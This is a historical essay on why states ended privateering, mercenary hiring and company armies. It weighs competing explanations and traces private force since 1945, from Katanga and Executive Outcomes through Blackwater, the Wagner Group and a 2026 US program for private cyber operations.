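The United States told foreign governments at once that it would not use privateers. It had the stronger navy and wanted Europe to stay neutral, so it had little to gain from alarming European merchants. Congress had provided $50 million for defense in March, and the navy spent almost $30 million of that, much of it on buying ships. The navy also borrowed four fast Atlantic liners and their crews, and put its own captains in command. The liners scouted, carried troops and captured Spanish ships. A Spanish artillery officer, Severo Gómez Núñez, insisted that this was privateering.

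Spain formally reserved its right to issue letters of marque but instead organized auxiliary cruisers under naval command. Its foreign minister told his ambassadors to explain in confidence that Spain would not use the right for the time being, provided the neutral powers stayed strictly neutral. This was mainly a warning to Britain, which was sympathetic to the Americans and depended on their wheat and cotton. At very little expense, Spanish agents on the Pacific coast also spread false rumors of a privateer near the route of the Yukon gold ships.

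Wagner gives several reasons why Spain never carried out its threat to use privateers. Spain was looking for an ally in Europe and presented itself as the law-abiding victim of American aggression. It lacked money, guns and seaworthy ships even for its navy. He also argues that Spanish leaders would have thought privateering dishonorable. The first two reasons are convincing, but the third is less so, because Gómez Núñez thought there was "no possible excuse" for not using privateers. Spain's government cannot have thought the practice unthinkable either, or its threat would have made no sense.

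The Spanish admiral Pascual Cervera thought that modern ships had made privateering nearly impossible. Wagner disagrees, pointing to the American liners, whose civilian crews did well, and to other auxiliary ships, on which volunteers with little experience learned the work within weeks. This shows that civilians could operate a steam-powered raider but leaves open whether anyone could make money from one. The navy did not need the liners to earn back their cost, whereas a private owner would have had to pay for coal and repairs while neutral ports refused to let him sell his prizes.

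### The line drawn at The Hague

By 1907 governments needed a rule to distinguish privateers from merchant ships serving in a navy. The Seventh Hague Convention, on the conversion of merchant ships, made state control the test. The ship had to have a commander named on the navy's list and a crew under military discipline. It also had to carry the outward marks of a warship and follow the laws of war, and the state had to add it to its published list of warships as soon as possible.

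| | Privateer | Prussian volunteer ship, 1870 | American liner *St. Louis*, 1898 | Converted ship under the 1907 rules |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Owner | Private | Private | Private, on loan to the navy | Not regulated |
| Commander | Captain chosen by the owners | Merchant officer taken into naval service | Navy captain | Commissioned naval officer |
| Crew | Hired by the owners | Found by the owner, under naval discipline | The shipping line's own men | Under military discipline |
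| Reward for success | Share of prizes | Payment for destroying warships | Prize money | Not regulated |

A foreign court might not have accepted that the crew of the *St. Louis* was under military discipline, although nobody doubted who was in command. Her captain said later that she was the only one of the four liners that had not adopted navy enlistments and routine.

The delegates' disagreement about conversion on the high seas mattered to neutrals because a vessel might leave a neutral port as a merchant ship and become a warship once out of sight. A conference in London in 1908 and 1909 also failed to settle the question.

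Spain and Mexico joined the Declaration fully in 1908 and 1909. Spain had kept its right to use privateers in case American ones attacked its Caribbean colonies. After it lost those colonies in 1898, the right had little purpose.

### Why the United States stopped too

The United States had not used privateers for almost a century, but it refused to sign the Seventh Convention's ban on them, which nearly every other naval power accepted. Its delegates had instructions not to accept the ban until private property at sea was protected from navies. Their proposal for this protection won twenty-one votes, including those of Germany, Austria-Hungary and Italy. Eleven countries voted against it, among them Britain, France, Russia and Japan, and eleven more did not respond.

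Crawford shows that the Americans were defending an old position rather than a weapon they planned to use. By 1907 the United States had a large navy and a diminished merchant fleet, so it had fewer ships suited to privateering and less need for it. The naval strategist Alfred Thayer Mahan wanted the government to abandon its traditional policy, since a strong navy could benefit from the right to capture enemy merchant ships. He still saw a use for private vessels, and in a war plan of 1890 he proposed arming every fast American ship and sending it against enemy trade to force the enemy to divide its fleet.

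Attitudes to profit in war were also changing. Quakers and peace societies had long said that privateering taught men to rob, and in 1820 the Massachusetts Peace Society suggested that naval crews should not receive prize money either. Congress abolished prize money in 1899 and brought navy pay roughly into line with army pay. Sailors had been paid less on the grounds that they could earn more from captures. This reform came a year after the United States had renounced privateers in the war with Spain, so it cannot explain that decision, but it removed Marcy's objection that naval crews profited from captures too.

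The growth of the navy explains the disuse of privateering better than Tabarrok's account does. It gave the government a force it could direct and took up the ships and sailors that privateers would have needed. Tabarrok argues instead that privateering fell into disuse after the federal government made it hard to monitor privateers' performance. This does not fit 1898 well, because prize courts were still operating and could have counted and valued each capture, much as they had in 1812.

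### What Congress can still do

The U.S. Constitution still gives Congress the power to "grant Letters of Marque and Reprisal" and bars the states from issuing them. Legal Theory Blog's *Goldstein on the Marque and Reprisal Clause* (2026) summarizes an article in which Jonathan Goldstein argues that the clause presupposed privately owned armed ships. He reads it as giving Congress power over the use of such ships to fight for the United States, not a general power to license their ownership.

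In 1961 the United States ratified the Convention on the High Seas, which defines a warship in much the same way as the Hague rules. Crawford regards this as giving up privateering by implication. The treaty did not change the Constitution, and if Congress authorized privateers today, American courts would apply that law over the earlier treaty. Other governments would not have to accept that, and they could close their ports to prizes as Britain did in 1861.

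Congress has not used its power to authorize letters of marque since the War of 1812, except in the 1863 law that Lincoln left unused. Supporters were still proposing new letters in 2026. Rabkin (2015) explains in *The Legend of the Privateer Airship and the Currents that Lifted It* that the United States did not, despite a popular story, issue one in 1942 for a Goodyear blimp hunting Japanese submarines off the Pacific coast. The story apparently grew out of confused newspaper reports during a wartime debate about how far private people could take part in military operations.

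## Competing explanations of why states suppressed private violence

Governments ended privateering by treaty. They used military reform and national laws to stop hiring foreign armies, and most company armies ended in bankruptcy or a government takeover. These changes came within about a century and a half, after private force had been normal for much longer. Scholars have attributed them to pressure from other governments, Britain's naval interests, the rising profits of trade, stronger states, the growth of capitalism, and moral objections.

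Several of these explanations could be true at once, and they are hard to test. As Thomson points out, private violence ended only once, and its various forms are not fully independent cases. Comparing privateers, hired soldiers and companies can show where an explanation fails, but not exactly how much each cause contributed.

### Pressure from other governments

In Thomson's account, the pressure to suppress private violence came from other rulers, not from a ruler's own subjects. When private fighters harmed foreigners, the foreigners' ruler demanded that the fighters' home government answer for it. Governments dealt with these disputes one at a time, by giving up or restricting whichever practice had caused the trouble. These separate decisions eventually produced a general monopoly on external violence that nobody had planned.

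Piracy in the Indian Ocean shows how such pressure could work. Around 1700, English-speaking pirates were robbing Indian ships. The Mughal emperor suspected that they were working with the East India Company, so he made the company responsible for his ships' safety. When it began escorting them, the pirates no longer had a reason to spare the company's own ships and attacked those too. The company then demanded protection from the Royal Navy. Although the emperor had no way to threaten Britain itself, he could put pressure on it by threatening a company it wanted to protect.

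If Thomson is right, foreign complaints should come before each change, and domestic demands should matter little. The laws on foreign enlistment fit this well, since the United States acted after British protests and Britain acted after Spanish ones. But no foreign government made Prussia stop recruiting foreigners for its own army, and Avant's explanation, military defeat, fits that case better. The English East India Company also fits Thomson's explanation poorly, because Parliament first took control of the company's affairs when it was nearly bankrupt.

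Privateering only partly fits Thomson's explanation. Neutral governments complained about it for more than two centuries, but mostly got tighter rules rather than abolition. Thomson writes that it ended for good only when Britain, the strongest naval and commercial power, came to see it as a problem.

Thomson concedes that the leaders who agreed to the Declaration of Paris in 1856 "knew precisely what they wanted to achieve", which was to abolish privateering. Her word "unintended" can therefore apply only to the combined result, the end of private force in general. The evidence supports that narrower claim. The British government that signed the Declaration had just hired foreign soldiers for the Crimean War, and it still left India to a company with its own army. Ministers who wanted to end all private force would hardly have done either. Three decades later, Britain chartered new companies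 to govern parts of Africa.

However, showing that nobody planned the monopoly does not explain why it arose. If governments gave up each practice for its own reasons, the monopoly was the combined result of those decisions, and explaining it requires explaining each case.

Thomson also tries to explain why the change came in the nineteenth century. By about 1800, states had given up nearly all their claims to parts of the high seas, so governments had to decide who was responsible for violence there. The American and French revolutions had also made citizens the source of a state's authority, and a government that acted in its citizens' name could not easily disown what they did abroad. As evidence, Thomson says the solutions came from "legalistic" states such as the United States, Switzerland and Britain rather than bureaucratic ones such as France, Spain and Prussia.

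Her own list of laws on foreign military service counts against this. Austria and Denmark, both absolute monarchies, passed such laws in 1803, followed by Napoleonic France in 1804, Britain in 1819, and Switzerland in the 1850s. A French minister proposed the ban on privateering, and the United States refused it. The revolutions may have mattered in other ways, for instance by creating citizen armies, but republics and constitutional governments did not consistently lead in suppressing private violence.

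### The interests of the strongest navy

Another explanation is that Britain abolished privateering because it was the best weapon available to countries with weak navies. Lemnitzer's archival work supports this account of British ministers' motives. The explanation also correctly predicts which countries would refuse the ban. The three that rejected it, the United States, Spain and Mexico, all had reason to fear a war with a stronger naval power.

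Many other weak states probably agreed because small trading countries expected to be neutral in most wars. The Declaration protected a country's cargoes whenever others fought, whereas the right to commission privateers was useful only when the country was itself at war. The powers had made the four rules indivisible, so a country could not accept the protection and keep its privateers.

Thomson is right that the abolition of privateering was a bargain, but Britain could set many of the terms because it was giving up the right to seize enemy goods on neutral ships.

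Power explains less about the suppression of hired soldiers than about the end of privateering. Thomson notes that Britain objected to both privateers and mercenaries but sought an international ban only on privateers. She also stresses that other states copied their foreign enlistment laws from the United States, which was then a weak country. Yet she writes elsewhere that Britain "basically forced" the Americans to stop their citizens fighting for France. So a great power helped to produce the first of these laws, even if it did not make other countries copy it.

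Among the company cases, rivalry between powers mattered most in Canada, where Britain wanted to block American expansion. In India, Britain had defeated its main European rival before it took over government from the company.

### What a merchant could earn

A government can license privateers only if shipowners want licenses. Hillmann and Gathmann argue that British merchants gradually stopped wanting them because ordinary trade became more profitable than privateering.

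They took every tenth entry from the Admiralty's surviving registers of commissions between 1689 and 1815, which gave them 2,483 in all. They matched these to prize court records and collected 1,080 prize values from other sources. They then estimated how the number of commissions in a given year changed with the volume of trade and the size of navies. The calculation allowed for long-term trends, the number of commissions in the previous year, and how much of the year Britain was at war. In their sample, which covers a tenth of all commissions, they found that:

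- an extra £1 million of French trade, which meant more ships to capture, went with about two more commissions
- an extra £1 million of British trade, which meant better alternatives to raiding, went with about half a commission fewer
- an extra Royal Navy ship went with about a quarter of a commission fewer.

The table shows how privateering changed. Takings are in prices of 1700.

| War | Privateers per 100 British merchant ships | Ships fitted out mainly to raid | Prizes per privateer | Expected takings per privateer |
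|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1702–13 | 41 | No figure | 0.88 | £229 |
| 1739–48 | 17 | 377 | 0.34 | £1,859 |
| 1756–63 | 23 | 478 | 0.23 | £2,769 |
| 1775–83 | 36 | 805 | 0.49 | £3,644 |
| 1793–1802 | 18 | 216 | 0.12 | £278 |
| 1803–15 | 9 | 175 | 0.10 | £282 |

After 1783 British trade grew quickly, while France, the main source of prizes, lost much of its trade. French exports in 1797 were 36 percent of their level just before the Revolution. In Bristol, 60 of 89 leading merchants who both traded and invested in privateers stopped privateering before they stopped trading. Among the city's slave traders, 44 percent of those who started before 1780 also invested in privateers, compared with 28 percent of those who started later.

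An owner might stop raiding even while it still made money. Suppose a cruise brings in £3,644, the average for 1775–83, and that the owner's costs, including the crew's share, are £3,000. He makes £644. If the same ship would earn £500 on a trading voyage, he sends her raiding. Now suppose that trading profits rise by 55 percent, as slave traders' profits per captive did between the 1770s and the 1790s. The trading voyage now earns £775. The cruise would still make £644, but the owner is £131 better off if he trades. (The costs and the £500 are invented for the example.)

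Takings from prizes also fell sharply. The ten owners of the *Enterprise* of Liverpool spent £2,033 fitting her out in 1779, and average takings of £278 would have covered about a seventh of that.

This average probably exaggerates the collapse, though, because it includes merchant ships that carried a commission but were not really looking for prizes. By the 1790s these made up nearly nine-tenths of all privateers. In the Napoleonic War of 1803 to 1815, merchants got commissions partly because a commission let a ship sail without a convoy. If the dedicated raiders took all the prizes, the number per raider fell by more than a third, from about 1.6 in the American war to about 1.0 in the Napoleonic War, while the average for all privateers fell by about four-fifths. Part of the decline in prizes therefore resulted from merchants giving up raiding, rather than causing them to give it up.

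Expected takings were even lower in 1702–13 than in the 1790s, yet privateering was far more popular. Something other than takings must have changed by the 1790s, and better opportunities in trade are a good candidate. But the surviving prize values are not a random sample, so comparisons across the whole century are uncertain.

Hillmann and Gathmann calculate that changes in British and French trade account for 54 percent of the decline in privateering after 1783, and that the navy's growth accounts for 16 percent. These percentages seem to come from a mistake in the units. The paper multiplies commissions per £1 million of trade by the change in trade in millions of pounds, which gives a drop of 54 commissions, not 54 percent. Since the number of privateers in the sample fell only from 80 to 40, the estimates predict a larger decline than occurred. The comparison between the two causes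 still holds because the paper treats both in the same way, and by these estimates trade had more than three times the effect of the navy.

Even so, the navy contributed to the growth in trade. After 1784, enemies captured fewer British slave ships when the navy was larger. Losses to storms and other natural hazards did not fall, which suggests that naval protection reduced the captures.

The study explains why privateering was declining in Britain long before the ban, and probably why few British merchants defended it in 1856. It also explains why French owners, who had lost much of their ordinary trade, kept raiding. But it can't explain the ban itself, because governments would not have needed a treaty to stop privateering if it had become unprofitable everywhere. British ministers worried about American shipowners, who might have found it profitable again once a war cut off their trade.

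The same reasoning helps explain the case of the Dutch company, whose territories cost more to govern than its trade earned. It may also apply to hired soldiers, since men with better jobs at home have less reason to enlist abroad, but the study did not test this.

### The cost of private and public navies

In *Privateering and the Private Production of Naval Power*, Anderson and Gifford (1991) note that private firms ran lighthouses, which economists often cite as a service only a government can provide, and then turn to private warships. If private owners could supply naval power too, they must have stopped for some reason other than inability. One possible reason is that government navies outcompeted them.

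Private owners paid for privateers, so the navy's advantage cannot have been a lower cost to the treasury. But governments needed navies anyway for tasks such as blockades and convoys. Once they had paid for the ships, letting naval captains capture merchant vessels too cost little extra. Privateers then had to compete for prizes with ships that did not need to make a profit.

Hillmann and Gathmann doubt that competition from the navy was decisive. If the navy had been taking the sailors that privateers needed, it should have grown faster than the merchant fleet. Instead, there were 2.1 naval seamen for every merchant seaman in the Seven Years' War, 1.7 in the American war, 2.0 in the 1790s and only 1.1 in the Napoleonic War. They also ask why the navy would have driven out dedicated raiders but not merchant ships with commissions. This argument is weaker, because merchant ships made money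 from cargo and had other reasons to carry a commission, so they could have stayed in business even if the navy took most of the prizes.

### State capacity

Charles Tilly's account of state-building suggests a broader version of this argument. Rulers needed money and men for war, so they disarmed rivals within their territory and bargained with their subjects, who provided resources in return for property and political rights. Each success made the next easier. As Tilly put it, a near-monopoly of force made a government's offer of protection "more credible and more difficult to resist". Tilly thought rulers built national states inadvertently while fighting for their own ends, and Thomson describes the monopoly on external violence in much the same way.

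Tilly was writing about force inside a state's territory. His argument extends naturally to force abroad, where governments would stop using private force once they could pay for enough of their own. If so, the states with the best finances should have stopped first.

The wars between England and France after 1689 fit this fairly well. Mabee (2009) explains in *Pirates, Privateers and the Political Economy of Private Violence* that England could borrow heavily to build a battle fleet. France could not afford to maintain its large fleet and turned to attacking trade instead. In 1695 the military engineer Vauban argued that France should destroy English and Dutch overseas commerce because it paid for their war effort. The French government also lent royal warships to private raiders. England still used privateers but relied on them less.

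"State capacity" is too broad to explain why states stopped hiring foreign soldiers unless the explanation specifies what a state was capable of. Britain was better at raising money than almost any other state, which made it easier to hire foreign troops, and it went on doing so long after France and Prussia had stopped. France and Prussia replaced foreigners by drafting their own citizens, which required administrators and political support as well as money.

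The companies fit this explanation better, as Phillips and Sharman's account suggests. But the long delay before Britain took over the East India Company's army shows that ministers did not always replace a company as soon as they could.

Thomson objects more generally that a government's strength affects what it can enforce but does not explain what it decides to forbid. For example, the United States outlawed private military expeditions, known as filibustering, in 1794, when it was weak, and did not manage to stop them until after 1860.

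### From plunder to trade

Mabee criticizes Thomson for neglecting the economic system in which private violence made sense. Thomson had acknowledged that her book dealt only indirectly with the development of a capitalist world economy. Mabee argues that this omits a main cause, since privateers and pirates flourished because plunder was a normal way to gain wealth and power.

Under *mercantilism*, the economic policy of most European states in this period, rulers treated trade as a contest in which one country gained at another's expense. Long-distance merchants profited mainly by controlling a route and keeping competitors out, which let them charge high prices for goods they had bought far away. Violence could protect such a monopoly or break a rival's.

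In Mabee's account, this changed as merchants came to earn more from trade between empires and governments took over the protection of shipping. Merchants could stop arming themselves and accept taxes and regulation in return for this protection. Attacks on shipping then threatened a system that benefited merchants.

Local juries in Devon and Cornwall had changed in a similar way much earlier. They had often acquitted sea raiders, whose business supported coastal towns. According to the Stanford Humanities Center, the historian Mark Hanna found that juries turned against the raiders when the North Atlantic fisheries began to bring the towns new wealth. Bristol's merchants moved from raiding to trade in the late eighteenth century for much the same reason.

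Mabee also argues that Thomson's distinction between states and markets is anachronistic. European kings treated their states almost as personal property and sold or granted trade monopolies to favored merchants, so public and private interests were hard to separate. This is a fair criticism of how she classifies the companies, but it is less convincing for privateers. The four merchants who owned the *Cinque Ports Galley* with Mascall and the ship's captain knew that it belonged to them and not to the Crown.

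The move from plunder to trade explains why Britain turned against piracy after 1713, but it fits the history of privateering less closely. Mabee acknowledges that privateering flourished until the nineteenth century, and more British ships took out commissions in the American war than in any earlier one. Merchants who preferred trade in peacetime could still raid when a war made trade dangerous.

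The English East India Company is a better example, since Parliament opened its trade to competitors in 1813 and 1833. But the company kept its army for another twenty-five years, so ending a trade monopoly did not automatically end private military power. Hired soldiers are the hardest for this argument to explain, because they mostly fought for governments rather than for trade, and Britain was still hiring them when it was the world's leading industrial economy.

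*The flow and ebb of private seaborne violence in global politics* (Colas and Mabee, 2010) treats private violence as both a threat to the existing order and a source of strength for established authorities. This helps to explain why rulers suppressed it selectively rather than all at once. Britain, for example, could hang pirates who disrupted its trade while commissioning privateers who disrupted French trade.

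### What moral objection adds

Almost anyone who opposed private force could give a moral reason for doing so, so the useful cases are those in which morality and interest conflicted. In two such cases, states followed their interests. The United States left its earlier promise not to use privateers out of its 1799 treaty with Prussia because it had a small navy. In 1856 Clarendon condemned privateering as robbery, but Britain would not let Marcy extend the same principle to captures by the Royal Navy.

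Moral objection played a larger role in the decline of hired soldiers. Avant better explains when armies changed, but Percy's norm helps explain why the idea of a citizen army appealed to people. Moral objection seems to have mattered least in the decline of the companies, since Phillips and Sharman found that governments in the 1880s were still willing to let investors rule colonies.

Even when moral objection did not decide policy, it affected how governments presented and organized private force. In 1870 Prussia wanted to use merchant ships against France, and in 1898 Spain wanted to use them against the United States. Each planned to put the ships under naval command instead of issuing letters of marque. Their reasons were partly legal and diplomatic, but both governments evidently saw a disadvantage in using privateers openly.

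Stronger evidence would be a government that badly needed privateers and could have used them successfully, but refused because it thought privateering was wrong. Spain in 1898 comes closest, but it also had practical and diplomatic reasons for restraint.

### Whether the process could reverse

Thomson believes that once states began to take control of private violence, the process "did not allow for the reversal of state control, only for its expansion". She relies on Anthony Giddens's argument that control over violence develops differently from control over wealth. Factory owners depend on workers, who can organize and win back some power, but people whom a government has disarmed have no comparable leverage over it.

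This may explain why private groups could not take back their old powers by themselves, but a government could still return them. Britain, for example, suspended its ban on foreign enlistment in 1835. Her theory also gives no reason to expect that state control can only expand. If governments gave up private force because others held them responsible for it, they could take it up again once others stopped holding them responsible.

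The table compares how well the explanations fit and when each would lead us to expect a reversal.

| Explanation | Privateers | Hired soldiers | Companies | Reversal is likely if |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pressure from other governments | Partly | Well for enlistment laws, poorly for hiring | Poorly | Governments stop holding each other responsible |
| Great-power interest | Well | Partly | Partly | The strongest states gain more from private force than they lose |
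| Profits from trade | Well for the British decline, poorly for the ban | Untested | Partly | Merchants lose their trade but can still capture and sell valuable goods |
| State capacity | Partly | Partly | Well | Governments need force that they cannot afford or organize themselves |
| From plunder to trade | Partly | Poorly | Partly | Closed markets make seizing wealth more profitable than exchange |
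| Moral objection | Weakly | Partly | Poorly | People come to see private fighters as legitimate defenders |

Private force returned at least twice after 1856. The profit and state-capacity explanations would both predict the Confederacy's use of privateers in 1861, but Confederate privateering practically ended within a year, after Britain and other neutral countries closed their ports to prizes.

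Some of the companies chartered from the 1880s to rule colonies lasted much longer. Other European governments had little reason to object, since several were chartering companies of their own. Pressure from other governments therefore seems a better explanation of why privateering stayed suppressed than of why states first gave up private force.

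## Private force since 1945

Hired soldiers reappeared after 1945, though privateers did not. In July 1960, days after the Congo became independent of Belgium, the mining province of Katanga broke away. Its leader, Moïse Tshombe, recruited several hundred Europeans and white southern Africans to fight beside Belgian officers, and paid them largely from the revenue of a Belgian copper company. No government recognized Katanga. In November 1961 the UN Security Council authorized UN troops to arrest and deport the mercenaries by force, and the secession collapsed in January 1963. The next year Tshombe became prime minister of the whole Congo and hired mercenaries again, now with American and Belgian support, to put down a rebellion.

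The mercenaries did much the same work both times. In Katanga they took orders from an unrecognized government, and other countries had no state to hold responsible for the results. In 1964 they took orders from a recognized government that answered for the results, which made that arrangement compatible with the settlement of 1914.

In 1967 the Security Council condemned any state that tolerated the recruitment of mercenaries to overthrow the government of a UN member. This was the old rule against hostile expeditions, and the mercenaries' home governments neglected it much as American officials had neglected the Neutrality Act. In 1978 the French mercenary Bob Denard, a filibuster in the manner of William Walker, landed in the Comoros with about fifty men, overthrew the president and then ran the new president's guard for eleven years. France tolerated him until 1989, and sent troops to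 arrest him when he staged another coup in 1995.

Mike Hoare, who had commanded Tshombe's mercenaries in 1964, tried to seize the Seychelles in 1981. A customs officer found a gun in the group's luggage, and most of the group escaped to South Africa on a hijacked airliner. South Africa first released most of them and tried them only after foreign protests. It charged them with hijacking but not with the attempted coup, which South African officials had helped to prepare.

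### Who counts as a mercenary

In 1976 Angola tried thirteen foreigners, most of them British, who had fought for a losing side in its civil war. It executed four of them by firing squad. African governments wanted a general rule against mercenaries. The following year, diplomats updating the Geneva Conventions adopted Article 47 of Additional Protocol I, under which a mercenary has no right to be a combatant or a prisoner of war. His captors can therefore try him simply for fighting. But he counts as a mercenary only if he meets all six of the article's conditions.

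| Condition | Who falls outside it |
|---|---|
| Someone recruited him specially to fight in an armed conflict | Long-service foreign troops, such as the French Foreign Legion |
| He takes a direct part in the fighting | Most trainers, mechanics and planners |
| He fights essentially for private gain, and one side has promised him much more than its own soldiers of similar rank | Volunteers for a cause, and anyone on ordinary army pay |
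| He is not a national of a country in the conflict or a resident of territory that one side controls | Russians who fight for Russia in Ukraine |
| He does not belong to the armed forces of either side | Anyone the hiring government enlists |
| No outside state has sent him on official duty as one of its soldiers | Advisers on loan from an ally |

Motive is the hardest condition to prove. Lord Diplock's British committee on the recruitment of mercenaries for Angola had already concluded in 1976 that a definition based on motive would not work. The condition about armed forces is the easiest to avoid, because a government can commission the men it hires. When Papua New Guinea hired the British company Sandline in 1997 to fight rebels on Bougainville, the contract provided for the company's men to become special constables.

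A captor can also ignore the conditions that define a mercenary. In June 2022 a court run by Russian-backed separatists in Donetsk sentenced two British men to death, partly for being mercenaries, although both had been serving in Ukraine's marines. They went free in a prisoner exchange three months later.

Article 47 does not apply to ordinary civil wars, where most modern mercenaries have fought, and it penalizes the mercenary without forbidding governments to hire him. The 1989 UN convention against the recruitment, use, financing and training of mercenaries went further on both points. Its parties promise not to hire mercenaries and to prosecute or extradite them. The convention also covers people recruited to overthrow a government outside any war, but it kept the test of motive and the exception for members of the armed forces. It did not receive the twenty-two ratifications it needed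 until 2001, and none of the five permanent members of the Security Council joined.

Percy has argued that the law turned out badly partly because states took the moral norm against mercenaries seriously. They objected to mercenaries' motives, so they wrote motive into the definition. A less flattering explanation is that governments wanted to outlaw other people's mercenaries and keep their own. The African states' convention of 1977 supports this explanation, because it criminalized using mercenaries against another state or a people seeking self-determination but left governments free to hire them against their own rebels.

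### Executive Outcomes, Blackwater and the Montreux Document

Two African governments soon used that freedom to hire Executive Outcomes, a company that Eeben Barlow, a former South African officer, had founded in 1989. Angola hired it in 1993 and Sierra Leone in 1995, when rebels were close to the capital, Freetown. With a few hundred men and some helicopters, the company drove the rebels back and retook the main diamond fields. Sierra Leone struggled to pay, and a mining firm with close links to the company held diamond concessions there.

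Executive Outcomes could not make war on its own account, as a company-state could, although it fought in a country whose minerals enriched its associates. When a peace agreement in November 1996 required the company to leave, it left. A coup overthrew the government four months after it left. The president's formal power to dismiss the company was therefore of limited use, because he had no other force that could protect him.

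South Africa, the home state of Executive Outcomes, had not sent the company abroad and had no law suited to controlling it. In 1998 its parliament passed a law requiring government permission to provide military services in foreign conflicts, and the company closed soon afterwards. In 2005 Mark Thatcher, the son of the former British prime minister, pleaded guilty to breaking this law. He had helped pay for a helicopter that plotters wanted for a coup in Equatorial Guinea.

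On September 16, 2007, guards from the American company Blackwater, who were protecting U.S. State Department staff in Baghdad, opened fire in Nisour Square and killed seventeen civilians, by the Iraqi count. The State Department had decided to use armed guards and had chosen what they should protect, but the guards themselves decided to shoot. An order left over from the occupation shielded them from Iraqi courts. The guards argued that the American law on contractors' crimes abroad did not apply to them either, because it covered people who supported the Defense Department's mission and they worked for the State Department. An American jury convicted four of them in 2014, and President Trump pardoned all four in December 2020.

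The United States hired Blackwater's guards to work under its own authority, so the company did not break the state's monopoly on the decision to use force. The failure was in accountability for the guards' killing of civilians in Nisour Square, Baghdad, in 2007. Four guards were convicted seven years later, and President Trump pardoned them in 2020.

In September 2008 seventeen states, including the United States, Iraq, Angola, Sierra Leone and South Africa, endorsed the Montreux Document, which grew out of an initiative by Switzerland and the Red Cross. The document, which is not a treaty, sets out the existing duties of the states where a military company is hired, works or is based, and adds a list of good practices. Motive and nationality play almost no part in it. A state is responsible for a company's violations if it has made the company part of its armed forces, given it governmental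 powers, or directed or controlled what it did. However, the contract alone does not make the state responsible. A government that wants deniability can therefore hire a company and avoid leaving evidence of its orders.

### The Wagner Group

Russia did not endorse the Montreux Document, and it took deniability further than the United States had. The Wagner Group appeared in 2014 among the Russian-backed forces in eastern Ukraine. Yevgeny Prigozhin, a businessman with large government catering contracts, founded the group, and Dmitry Utkin, a former officer in the special forces of Russian military intelligence, commanded it. Russian law made mercenary service a crime and did not provide for private military companies, yet Wagner trained next to a military intelligence base in southern Russia. Prigozhin denied any connection with Wagner for eight years and sued journalists who reported one.

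Russia's denials about Wagner had their most serious test in Syria, where the group fought for the government and a company linked to Prigozhin reportedly had a contract for a quarter of the oil and gas from fields it recaptured. On February 7, 2018, several hundred pro-government fighters, many of them from Wagner, advanced on a post where American soldiers were stationed. American commanders had a telephone line to the Russian military, and the U.S. defense secretary, James Mattis, later told the Senate that the Russian high command had said the attackers were not its people, and that he had then ordered them destroyed. Estimates of the dead range from a few dozen to several hundred.

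Deniability helped both governments that night. Russia did not have to treat the deaths as an attack on its army, and the United States could fire without starting a war with Russia. But it harmed the fighters, whom their government had disowned while they were within range of American aircraft.

In January 2020 President Vladimir Putin said that any Russians fighting in Libya did not represent the Russian state or receive money from it. In 2021 the Russian foreign minister, Sergei Lavrov, similarly said that Mali had approached a private company and that his government had nothing to do with it. Mali, which unlike Russia had joined the 1989 convention against mercenaries, said that it was dealing with the Russian state and that the new arrivals were instructors. Each government thus referred questions about them to the other or to a company. In March 2022 Malian soldiers and what UN investigators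 called "foreign military personnel" killed at least 500 people in the town of Moura.

In the Central African Republic, Wagner guarded the president and trained soldiers from 2018, and companies in its network received rights to mine gold and diamonds. As with privateering, the home government paid less when the fighters could live on what they took. But unlike a privateer, Wagner had no public commission from which foreigners could learn whom to complain to.

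After Russia invaded Ukraine in 2022, it could no longer pretend that Wagner was independent of the state. Prigozhin recruited in prisons, where he offered convicts pardons that only the president could grant. He admitted in September 2022 that he had founded Wagner. By early 2023 the American government estimated that he had 50,000 men in Ukraine, about 40,000 of them convicts. Wagner's men did most of the fighting for Bakhmut, while Prigozhin publicly accused the defense ministry of withholding ammunition.

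On June 10, 2023, the Russian defense ministry ordered all "volunteer formations" to sign contracts with it by July 1. This would have ended Prigozhin's independence, and he refused. On June 23 he claimed that the army had attacked his camps. The next day his men occupied the military headquarters in Rostov-on-Don, shot down several Russian aircraft and drove toward Moscow. They turned back about 200 kilometers from the capital after the president of Belarus negotiated a deal that let Prigozhin leave.

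Three days after the mutiny, Putin told soldiers that the state had fully financed Wagner, spending more than 86 billion rubles, roughly a billion dollars, on the group's pay and bonuses between May 2022 and May 2023. In July he told the newspaper *Kommersant* that Wagner did not legally exist because Russia had no law on private military organizations.

The Russian state supplied Wagner with money, weapons, a training ground and access to prisoners, which are strong grounds for holding the state responsible. But Wagner was not simply part of the Russian army, because it had an owner who could refuse to sign a contract with the defense ministry. Russia had given a private man some of its power to make decisions, and it learned how much when he defied it, as Emperor Ferdinand had with Wallenstein.

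The state then took back the rest of that power. Prigozhin and Utkin died when their plane crashed on August 23, 2023. Two days later Putin ordered members of volunteer formations to swear an oath to Russia. Some of Wagner's men joined the national guard or the army, and the defense ministry formed the Africa Corps to take over much of Wagner's work abroad. In June 2025 Wagner announced that it was leaving Mali, while the Africa Corps stayed. By that summer Russia was also pressing the Central African Republic to replace Wagner with the Africa Corps.

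Wagner broke the settlement mainly because Russia refused for nine years to take responsibility for a force it paid and armed. The Africa Corps may treat civilians no better, but Russia can't call it a private business.

### American companies against foreign hackers

In 2026, by contrast, the United States moved toward more private participation under written government orders. The White House's *Expanding Capabilities to Combat Transnational Cyber-Enabled Crime* (2026), a memorandum President Trump signed on August 12, creates a program for American companies to break into foreign criminals' computers and, with approval, disrupt or destroy those computers. According to an accompanying fact sheet, the White House's *President Donald J. Trump Expands Capabilities to Combat Transnational Cyber-Enabled Crime* (2026), American consumers reported losing more than $20.8 billion to such crime in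 2025.

An operation would work like this:

1. A company passes a vetting process and signs a contract with the Department of Justice or the Department of Homeland Security. The department may require a bond or escrow of at least $1 million, which the company loses if it breaks the contract.
2. The company collects information about a criminal group, partly through commercial agreements with other firms and public agencies, and proposes an operation.
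3. Two directors, one from each department, review the proposal. The procedures must also keep it from clashing with the work of diplomats, the military and the intelligence agencies.
4. The company may act only after it has written approval and direction. If it strays outside the approved plan, for instance into a computer in the United States, it must stop and report this immediately.

The directors cannot approve an operation that is likely to kill or seriously injure someone, or that would amount to a use of force under international law. The memorandum leaves open whether anyone else could approve one, as Cooper and Chertoff (2026) point out in *White House Unveils Program to Authorize Private-Sector Cyber Surveillance and Disruption Operations*.

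CNN called the companies "cyber privateers". *Missed the Marque* (Hardy, 2026) notes that the memorandum never mentions letters of marque or prize and offers no apparent financial incentive. Officials must also approve every operation, whereas privateer captains chose which ships to chase. The program more closely resembles the converted merchant ships of the 1907 Hague convention, which served under a navy's command. The main difference from those ships is that the companies suggest the targets, so they will influence which criminals the government pursues.

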